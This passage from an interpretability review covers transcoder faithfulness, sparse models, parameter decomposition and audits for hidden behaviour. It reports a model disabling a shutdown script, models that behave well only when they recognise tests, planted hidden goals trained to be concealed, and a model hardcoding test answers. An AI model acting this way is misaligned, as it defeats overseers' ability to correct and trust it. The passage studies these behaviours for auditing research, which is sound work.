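Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom to diverge from the model's mechanism, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the outputs of many later ones. Ameisen and colleagues found a possible example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, which starts a chain of Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph doesn't show this exchange. They acknowledge that if the original model also works this way, the cross-layer transcoder is mechanistically unfaithful.

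*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tests the problem in a model with a known mechanism. The researchers set the weights by hand so that the model decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d, where each input is either +1 or −1. The first layer makes the two comparisons with four neurons, and the second layer combines them with one:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1),  f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

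g = ReLU(c − d − 1),  h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, then e and g are 1 and f and h are 0, so the output i is 2 − 1 = 1. If c and d are equal instead, g is also 0 and the output is 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, with room for 32 features in each layer. It reproduced both layers perfectly but used no features in the second layer. Eight features in the first layer worked as a lookup table. Four activated on the four input combinations for which the answer is yes, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final output. The other four corrected the intermediate values when one of the comparisons failed. Per-layer transcoders also reproduced the model perfectly, but their second layer read the intermediate values, as the original model's second layer does.

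A simple version of the substitute shows how hard the difference can be to detect from outputs. One feature could be ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3), which is 1 for the combination in the example and 0 for the other 15. Three similar features would cover the other combinations with a positive answer. The four features give the same final output as the original for every input between −1 and 1, including fractions that never appeared in training. The outputs differ only outside that range. For example, when a = 1.5, b = −1.5 and c = d = 0, the original outputs 1 and the substitute outputs 0.

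Intervening on the intermediate step reveals the difference. In the example, setting e to 0 before the second layer reads it changes the original model's output from 1 to 0. In the cross-layer transcoder, the second layer doesn't use e, so the output should stay at 1. The researchers confirmed that cutting the connection between the layers breaks the original model.

The researchers attribute the shortcut to the sparsity penalty, which increases only slightly when an already active feature writes to more layers. A common form of the penalty depends on the length of the single vector formed by joining all the feature's output vectors. Four vectors of length 1 have a joint length of √4 = 2, whereas the lengths for four separate features with one such vector each would add up to 4. The researchers suggest penalizing each layer's vector separately, which would remove this advantage, but they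 had not tested it. Someone who tried a similar change on Qwen 3 models reported little effect on how active features were distributed across layers.

No one knows the true circuit in language models, so the evidence is indirect. The researchers trained cross-layer and per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small. The cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also compared attribution graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With per-layer transcoders, all the layers contributed fairly evenly to the output, but with a cross-layer transcoder, the contributions came almost entirely from the first two layers. This comparison used published transcoders from different sources, so differences in training could explain part of the gap.

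The two kinds of graph also differ on how Gemma recites the MIT software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, some features promote forms of the word "sell" and others promote present-tense verbs, which suggests that the model combines ordinary grammar with a memorised correction. The cross-layer graph has no counterpart to the present-tense features and traces the answer mainly to features in the first two layers, which suggests that the model simply looks up the text.

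To check that the present-tense features were real, the researchers had a language model write 20 prompts containing lists of present-tense verbs and 20 control prompts. The features responded to 11 of the verb prompts and none of the controls. Pushing the features in the opposite direction changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on an invented licence. This is good evidence that the model has a general mechanism for verb forms that the cross-layer graph omitted. It doesn't show that the rest of the per-layer graph is right, and the researchers acknowledge that per-layer transcoders might sometimes produce intermediate steps that aren't in the model.

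Critics raised two main objections. The first was that the licence example might only show that this transcoder missed a feature, as any imperfect transcoder will. The second was that a one-step circuit can give the right answer for every permitted input in the toy model, so it is debatable whether the missing step matters. One critic cared about unfaithfulness only if it led to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers replied that two methods of multiplication can agree on all numbers and still differ. The critic's standard may be enough to predict outputs, but not to disable the intermediate step.

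### Disturbing both models

Ameisen and colleagues had already tested mechanistic faithfulness by intervention. Their local replacement model matches the original model exactly on the prompt being studied. They changed the activations at one token by the same amount in both models and compared how the later layers responded. They kept attention patterns fixed in both to isolate the effect of the MLPs and their replacements.

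One layer after the change, the responses of the original and replacement models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures would result if, for example, the original's activations moved by (1, 0) and the replacement's moved by (0.8, 0.6), which is broadly the right direction but with a substantial sideways error. The discrepancies grew over later layers because each layer received activations that were already wrong.

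Larger transcoders reconstruct activations more accurately, but the direction of their responses was slightly less faithful, and errors in the size of the responses grew much worse over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size arise because the local replacement model keeps the normalisation divisors fixed, whereas normalisation in the original model can shrink a disturbance as it passes through the layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar results, though their error was smaller after one layer and grew slightly faster in the largest versions.

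Individual predictions from the graphs did better. Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the model. (A rank correlation of 1 would mean the graph ordered all the effects correctly.) The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which interactions to investigate, but less reliable for predicting an intervention's exact effect many layers later.

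Some successful interventions are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a graph shows that feature A activates B and B activates C, suppressing A is almost certain to suppress B, because the method calculates that direct effect from the model's own fixed connections. The effect on C is the informative part. In their case studies, Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features together, tried different layers and reported results from the layer with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative values, not just zero, to change the model's answer.

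### Models trained to have simple circuits

Another approach is to make the original model simple enough that it needs no replacement. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained language models with mostly zero weights. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections.

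The models learned to predict Python code. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest circuit that performed well when they replaced the activity of everything else in the model with its average. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. Removing one of these circuits also severely damaged performance.

In one task, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers could draw the whole circuit, which has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines which mark the model writes.

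A circuit for closing nested lists gave stronger evidence, because it predicted an unexpected failure. The circuit estimates how deeply brackets are nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a long list would dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The full model did make this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. There would have been no particular reason to expect this mistake from a substitute that only matched the model's usual outputs.

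Such models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers do not expect them to match the best models. The researchers therefore trained some sparse models alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between the two sets of activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model, the probability of the other mark rose sharply, but a second example worked less well.

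A researcher replicated the work in 2026 with models trained on simple stories and confirmed that the sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the search for small circuits could also produce behaviour that the model didn't have. In a nonsense task, the correct next word was "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes, so the nonsense circuit was larger but still small enough to be mistaken for a real finding.

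Circuits for sensible tasks also worked differently from the model. In one circuit, an attention head that focused on the name in the full model attended equally to every word. The circuit still worked because it kept only signals that were strong on names and weak elsewhere. In another, a node that responded to men's names in the full model responded instead to women's names, with the opposite sign.

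The clearest failure involved sentences such as "When Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could either match the first person's gender or choose the opposite of the second person's. Pruning was run 100 times from different starting points, and 77 of the resulting circuits met the required performance on these sentences. However, only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. In such cases, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the circuits gave it a probability close to zero.

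These results count against the pruning method, not against training sparse models. Gao and colleagues had replaced ablated activity with averages, but the replication mostly used zero because this gave smaller circuits. Averages might have produced more faithful circuits, but a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she" would then have needed about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues had also noted that ablation with averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness.

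Other researchers have avoided pruning by examining the remaining weights one at a time. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models can be interpreted individually, far more than in an ordinary model.

### Requiring the parts to sum to the weights

Parameter decomposition works on ordinary models and also avoids building a replacement. It splits the model's weights into components that sum to the original weights. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) introduced an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*. They also required that the model need as few components as possible for each input and that each component be simple. They call the sum requirement faithfulness, but it is closer to conservation, since it concerns only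 the total.

Matching the model's weights is harder than matching its behaviour, because many different sets of weights can produce the same outputs. Components that sum to the model's weights must behave exactly like the model when all of them are active, but this is not guaranteed for the few components selected for a particular input. Those few might reach the right output by a different computation, so Braun and colleagues sometimes also trained them to match the model's intermediate activations.

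The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy models, but each component took up as much memory as the whole model. It also relied on gradients to estimate which components mattered, and researchers had to choose in advance how many would be active. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed these problems by splitting each table of weights W into much smaller pieces:

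W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece reads one direction in the incoming activations, v_c, and writes one direction to the output, u_c. A small additional network predicts each piece's importance for the current input, from 0 to 1. Training then weakens the unimportant pieces by random amounts and requires the output to stay the same.

The random ablation is essential because meaningless components can easily have the correct sum. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a single weight of 2. Someone could split the weight into components of 2, 2 and −2, and claim that the model uses only the first for an input of 1, only the second for an input of 3, and the third for neither. The components sum to 2, and the one supposedly in use always gives the right output by itself. But if the ablation removes only the third component when the input is 1, the total weight becomes 4 and the output is 4 instead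 of 2.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trick for a full-sized model. The trick uses a separate component for every training example, plus a final one that, like an error term in an attribution graph, makes the total correct whatever the others contain. The result is a lookup table that could be built without examining the model's internals.

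Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), replaces some of the random ablations with a search for the most damaging ones. Components count as unimportant only if no combination of full or partial ablations of them changes the output much. This also detects components that cancel each other. If one adds 1 to the output and another subtracts 1, removing both leaves the output unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both have to count as important.

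The rule still doesn't guarantee circuit completeness. When both switches in the OR model are on, a decomposition could list only A as important. B, the backup, would be among the components that sum to the weights, but the explanation of this output would omit it.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to every layer of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only the matrices that convert tokens to activations and back. They split its 24 weight matrices into 38,912 pieces, and about 10,000 ended up in use. An average of 205 mattered at each token. Whatever the pieces failed to reproduce went into a remainder for each matrix, which training was designed to make small and unnecessary. The table shows how well the model predicted text without these remainders. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted equally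 well.

| Parts of the model left active | Prediction loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Whole original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| All pieces, with unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

The pieces together are almost equivalent to the original model, but the short list of pieces for each input is not. The gap was larger in the adversarial test, where the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging ablations, 3.8 after 80 steps, and 40 after 320. Ablating some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces can therefore change the output drastically.

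It is unclear how much of this matters. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to adversarial ablation may be undesirable, because a long enough search can exploit tiny effects in parts of the model that are otherwise idle. They suggest requiring resistance only to ablations researchers might realistically perform, but have no precise standard. Still, their announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports that adversarial ablation was important for identifying which pieces mattered, and concludes that this casts some doubt on circuits found by other methods.

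VPD gave better predictions than transcoders trained in the usual way for a given number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the methods on the same objectives, although VPD's results depended less on which objective they used. Because VPD works with the model's real weights, it also allows direct edits. The researchers chose an example that looked easy to edit. They found a part involved in predicting emoticons and changed its output direction so that the model would complete them with "o". The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects.

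Requiring components to sum to the model's weights, rather than reproduce its activations, removes one source of error, because every combination of components is a possible setting of the original network's weights. A transcoder has no such restriction and can solve the task with a different architecture. But the sum does little to identify the right components, and most of the evidence for them comes from ablation. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that their graphs show how strongly components influence one another but not the functions that connect them, so the graphs cannot be used to calculate the model's output.

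The announcement describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Tests on larger models have so far covered only small parts of them. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) compares VPD with a newer method on models with up to 8 billion parameters, but decomposes only one table of weights in each. Larger models may also contain many circuits that are active on every token. A reply in the discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* conceded that VPD would have trouble separating such circuits, because it relies on different inputs needing different components.

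## Does finding hidden behaviour require a full account of the model?

Researchers who want to catch hidden behaviour disagree about how much of a model they need to understand. Some think only a full account could rule out a danger or prepare developers for unforeseen failures. Others think investigators can find most of what matters with partial tools, as long as they test each lead.

### The case for a complete list

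One successful search is enough to find a dangerous feature, but showing that a model has none requires a complete list of its features. Anthropic researchers used the term "enumerative safety" for the early hope that they could go through such a list and rule dangerous features out. However, even a large SAE lacked features for many of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could name, so failing to find a feature for deceiving users would be weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

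Leo Gao of OpenAI, first author of its papers on large SAEs and weight-sparse models, defends the goal of full understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. One of Gao's arguments is that very different models can give identical answers, such as one that shares its developers' aims and one that behaves well only because it expects to be tested. Gao compares testing from outside to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields little information per experiment and can build up a misleading picture. A proper debugger quickly exposes assumptions that programmers didn't know they were making.

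Gao also expects understanding to help with unforeseen failures and future kinds of AI. Developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to notice when the conditions it depends on no longer hold than developers who know only that it has worked so far.

"Full understanding" has no exact definition, but Gao argues that researchers can measure progress towards it. In one test, they replace a feature's real activations with those predicted from its written description and check how much worse the model performs. In another, called causal scrubbing, they swap activations between inputs that are equivalent according to an explanation, which should make no difference if the explanation is right. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao hopes for a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a small language model from 2018, but concedes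 that fully understanding neural networks might not be possible.

One commenter on the essay called the goal unattainable, because AI models absorb more detail from the world than any person could hold. Asking one question at a time would not avoid the problem, since being certain of an answer would still require showing that no other part of the model overturns it. The commenter had once hoped for strong arguments short of proof, but backup components and attention heads that push against the right answer make even those hard to construct.

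### The case for partial understanding

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team gave up on complete reverse-engineering. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had argued earlier that year that interpretability would not reliably find deception. The team sees no sign that the reconstruction error of SAEs and similar methods will go away, and self-repair makes the results of interventions harder to interpret. Models also now produce long chains of reasoning and use tools, so an explanation of a single token covers very little of what they do. The team says that researchers' understanding was highly incomplete in the cases where interpretability has been useful for safety.

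The team recommends choosing tasks with checkable answers, such as finding a goal that colleagues have secretly trained into a model, and trying the simplest methods first. It would let ambitious work continue, but judge it by its results on such tasks instead of by reconstruction error.

The team's experience with SAEs shaped this view. It spent much of 2024 improving them, but could not tell what a lower error meant in practice unless the error reached zero. It learned more by comparing them with probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled examples to detect a property in a model's activations. The researchers expected probes built on a few SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly did not. This counts against using SAEs to detect something that investigators can already specify, though Google DeepMind still considers them powerful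 for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

The team's main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate of misaligned behaviour in existing tests had dropped to 0%, largely because the model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. Although the researchers knew little about how the model recognised tests, they knew what they wanted to subtract. Altering activations can also change behaviour through side effects, and Google DeepMind calls ruling this out a core difficulty.

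Sometimes investigators need no access to the model's internals. A DeepMind team looked into why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. To test this, the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown came before everything else, and the model then always complied.

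In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat the ambitious and pragmatic positions as separate research programmes with different trade-offs. They consider it unclear whether current methods can catch the failures that behavioural tests miss.

### What an average leaves out

Researchers usually report completeness as an average, and averages say very little about rare behaviour. Suppose the trigger for a hidden behaviour occurs on 1 token in 100,000, and the direction that represents it carries 5% of the variance on those tokens. If those tokens otherwise vary as much as any others, an SAE that omits this direction increases its unexplained variance by

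0.00001 × 0.05 = 0.0000005

or 0.00005 percentage points. An SAE that previously left 20% of the variance unexplained would now leave 20.00005%. Even an SAE that lost everything on the trigger tokens would add only about 0.001 percentage points.

The unexplained variance would have to be below 0.00005%, which is 400,000 times lower than 20%, for the average alone to rule out this omission. Average faithfulness scores for circuits have the same weakness. A circuit that fails completely on one prompt in 100,000 and works perfectly on the rest still has an average score of 99.999%.

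Rare triggers are a problem for partial methods too. An investigator who examines 10,000 tokens of ordinary text has only about a 10% chance of seeing this trigger. The investigator needs a clue to the right input, such as an anomaly in the activations or a difference from an earlier version of the model.

### Cues that someone has to suspect first

Before SAEs became popular, researchers hoped that attribution would expose models that relied on irrelevant cues. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested this with image classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The researchers added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images of one category, so that the models learned to use that cue. They counted a model as defective if adding the cue to other images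 changed its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time. In normal models, this happened less than 10% of the time.

For images with the tag, the similarity score measured how closely each method's attribution map matched an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. A score of 1 means the maps are identical, and unrelated maps score close to 0.

| Attribution method | Hand X-rays, defective model | Hand X-rays, normal model | Dog breeds, defective model | Dog breeds, normal model |
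|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps highlighted the tag when a model relied on it, but also when a model ignored it. On dog breeds, the two cases were almost indistinguishable. Integrated gradients, the only one of the four methods that satisfies conservation, separated the two kinds of model best on hand X-rays but hardly at all on dogs. None of the methods reliably revealed a model's use of background blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

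An investigator who doesn't know about the tag might look only at images without it. On these images, three of the four methods produced maps for the defective model that were only weakly similar to those for the normal model (0.32 to 0.42), but the maps could not highlight a tag that wasn't there. The investigator would also rarely have a normal model for comparison.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). People who weren't warned about irrelevant cues gave the defective model a median of 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw only its predictions. The explanations may have made them slightly warier, but none of these groups clearly rejected the model. Among people who were warned, only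 those using TCAV rejected it, with a median of 2. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user has defined in advance, so it can only test for cues the user already suspects.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes how general this failure is and argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. In Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments, however, conserving methods performed close to chance at identifying spurious features.

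### A model with a planted goal

In 2025, Anthropic researchers ran an auditing game with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that they had given a hidden goal. The goal involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers trained the model on fabricated documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases without revealing why. Four teams that did not know the goal then tried to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

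*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that success depended heavily on access to the training data. In a follow-up with AI agents as the auditors, agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fabricated documents, but failed with an SAE whose training data lacked those documents. The SAE may therefore have worked mainly as a search tool for incriminating text. The auditors needed a dictionary that covered a particular concept, though not a complete one, and training on general text did not provide that coverage.

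Other Anthropic researchers traced how the goal affected the model's answers. They trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on text that included the fabricated documents but no conversations between users and an assistant. One feature responded to the supposed biases of reward models. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the topic, but in only one when they presented the same messages as plain text. Training had apparently tied the goal to the model's role as an assistant.

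Attribution graphs showed this and related features contributing to the odd behaviour, and the researchers confirmed their role by suppressing them. One supposed bias favoured following a poem with a verse about the poem itself. Suppressing the features cut the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. In a conversation about law schools, it cut the share of answers that ended by urging the user to report crimes to the emergency services from 42% to 6%, and the share that ended by encouraging them to vote from 56% to 0%. The chocolate habit relied more on other routes, probably because the model had been directly trained in it.

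A handful of features explained much of this behaviour. But the researchers already knew the goal, so the experiment shows that a partial account can confirm a hidden goal, not that someone would have found it unaided. They warned that finding nothing wrong with a model using their method would be only weak evidence of safety, because they could easily have missed the part that mattered.

### Descriptions in English

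Fraser-Taliente and colleagues audited the same kind of model with a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in English. It has two parts, both made from copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

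loss = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. This is the reconstruction requirement of an SAE, with a written description in place of a list of features.

The loss does not require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained the verbalizer on summaries written by Claude, and later penalised it for drifting too far from that style. The rebuilt activations explained 30% to 40% of the variance after the initial training and 60% to 80% by the end, so a description still left out at least a fifth of what the activation contained.

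These incomplete descriptions provided useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one case, the descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the model began replying in Russian, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. In another test, they rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and attribution graphs supported this.

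NLAs also revealed signs that Claude recognised tests without mentioning it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports such signs on 26% of problems from a popular coding benchmark, in 16% of cases in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Nobody can directly observe whether a model recognises a test, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the signs became less common when they rewrote prompts to look more like ordinary requests. In all 11 tests, the signs became less common or stayed equally common.

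An NLA is too slow to apply to every token of a long text, so researchers applied it to only 50 random tokens from each response. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, these samples showed that the model recognised the test less often than its written reasoning did. The model's written remarks about being tested took up only a small part of a long response, so the sample could easily miss them.

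The descriptions also contained many invented details. One description, of an activation from a rhyming couplet, quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. As training improved reconstruction, the descriptions left out less of the activation, but false claims about the text remained about as common. The descriptions did become more informative. They scored better on five tests of whether they revealed known facts about the input or the model's behaviour, though one score rose only from 83% to 86%.

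Removing a true claim from a description usually harmed reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims were more reliable when they described general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred at several tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses to test by other means.

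In a new version of the auditing game, AI agents with an NLA identified the hidden goal in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the model's training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded in less than 3% of attempts, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent noticed chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the response and found a reference to known biases of reward models. An SAE trained on the same general text had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. Descriptions from an NLA trained on a later layer didn't mention reward models either, so the result depended on choosing the right layer.

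It is also uncertain whether the decisive clue came from the activation. The verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, so it had itself learned from the fabricated documents and might have drawn on that memory instead. An auditor may not care, since the clue was correct. The NLA did not help agents that could search the data from the model's first stage of training. These agents often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately.

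### Identifying an activation without explaining it

The invented details point to a deeper problem with the score. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, a critique of the method, argues that a description can identify an activation without saying what the activation does. For example, a description might say that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor might need only the list of words. If so, someone could replace the claim about softening bad news with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, without lowering the score.

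The critique applies the same reasoning to the evidence on whether models recognise tests. Making a prompt more realistic changes both how artificial it looks and how likely the model is to treat it as a test. An activation that tracked only artificial wording would therefore respond in the same way as one that represented a belief about being tested. The researchers' experiments are stronger evidence that a relevant internal state exists than that this state is a belief.

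The advice to check descriptions by other means also works less well in the cases where auditors most need it. Researchers could confirm the cause of the language switching by finding the faulty training data, but auditors examining a deployed model with a hidden goal would have no planted answer to check against.

Interventions can help in some of these cases. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while a system prompt (background instructions from a developer) indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions of the model's activations to say that even numbers would bring a penalty, rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more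 often. This shows that the edited content affects the model's choice, which reconstruction alone would not show. It doesn't establish whether the original state was a belief about rewards, a representation of the instructions or just a leaning towards even numbers. Small changes to the prompt could also alter the behaviour.

The critique proposes using such edits routinely. If changing a claim doesn't change the rebuilt activation, the reconstruction score is not evidence for that claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the model's activations and check whether its behaviour matches the claim.

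### Fourteen behaviours instead of one

A single planted goal is a narrow basis for comparing tools. Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model, to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, some versions agreed with users who were wrong, and others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. They taught each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or documents describing it. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger form of this training, which made 56 models in all.

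An AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could always talk to the model, and it usually had one additional tool. The agent made ten guesses at the end of each run, which counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many generated texts for the model to continue outside the chat format | 58.0% |
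| Many generated prompts for the model to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Many generated openings for the model's replies | 51.6% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not look inside the model. They worked because an auxiliary model produced a wide variety of prompts. When the agent used the same techniques without the auxiliary model, it succeeded between 34.5% and 35.0% of the time, no better than with conversation alone.

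Tools that read or altered activations did less well. On models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. SAEs helped little on any type of model.

SAEs did help in one case, with models that expressed scepticism about AI regulation when specific legislation came up. For one of these models, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. The SAE showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, and this partial lead was enough for the agent to expose the bias by asking about AI policy. Tools that generated prompts or openings did better, succeeding in 15 of 16 runs.

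For another behaviour, none of the tools that used activations helped. The model gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic and treated everyone else normally. When the agent had the model write messages as a user, many of these imaginary users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

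The agent saw only the strongest features at one layer for 50 general prompts, after another model had filtered out groups of features with no common theme, so the experiment did not test complete dictionaries. A larger dictionary would not have fixed the main limitation, which is that features inactive on all 50 prompts never appear in the results. Too much information could also distract agents. Those that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and missed some behaviours that they would otherwise have found. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that more capable agents may make better use of such tools.

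### When a search finds nothing

In these audits, investigators succeeded by following partial leads. Completeness matters more when a search finds nothing. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden behaviour, and uses a tool that finds such behaviours 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the tool finds nothing, the chance that the model has a hidden behaviour falls to

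(0.1 × 0.42) / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) ≈ 4.5%

With a detection rate of 22%, the average across tools on the hardest models in AuditBench, repeated searches only reduce the chance of missing the behaviour to about 8%. With a rate of 15%, the best for NLAs in the auditing game, the chance is still 8.6%. Repeating the search helps if each attempt misses for a different reason, but not if the tool cannot represent the behaviour.

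Detection rates for real hidden behaviours are also unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that planted behaviours may be easier to find than those that arise more diffusely, because narrow training changes only a small and interpretable part of a model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety.

A complete list of features would remove the need to estimate how often a search misses, but only if readers recognised a dangerous feature when they saw it. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The SAE found features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and failed to discover the cheating.

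## Can the unexplained remainder be bounded or used as a warning?

An auditor who can explain only part of a model can still use the rest. Researchers have tried to prove limits on what the unexplained part can do, to watch it for signs of trouble, and to explain only what changed between two versions of a model. Some of these approaches require the unexplained part to be small, while others require only an accurate measurement of it.

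### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Running a model on every possible input would show exactly how accurate it is, but this is feasible only for tiny models. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether understanding a model could replace most of this work. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. On average, the models got 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible sequences right.

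The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next smaller one, then copies what it attends to. Because its output is a weighted average, a model that succeeds on simple sequences must also succeed on more varied ones. Roughly speaking, if a model answers 50 for 7, 7, 50, 12 and for 20, 20, 50, 12, along with a few similar sequences, it must also answer 50 for 7, 20, 50, 12. The researchers therefore only had to check sequences with at most three different numbers. They shortened the proof further by using more of the explanation. For instance, the head gives small numbers little weight, so they could treat those numbers as a group.

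| Proof method | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
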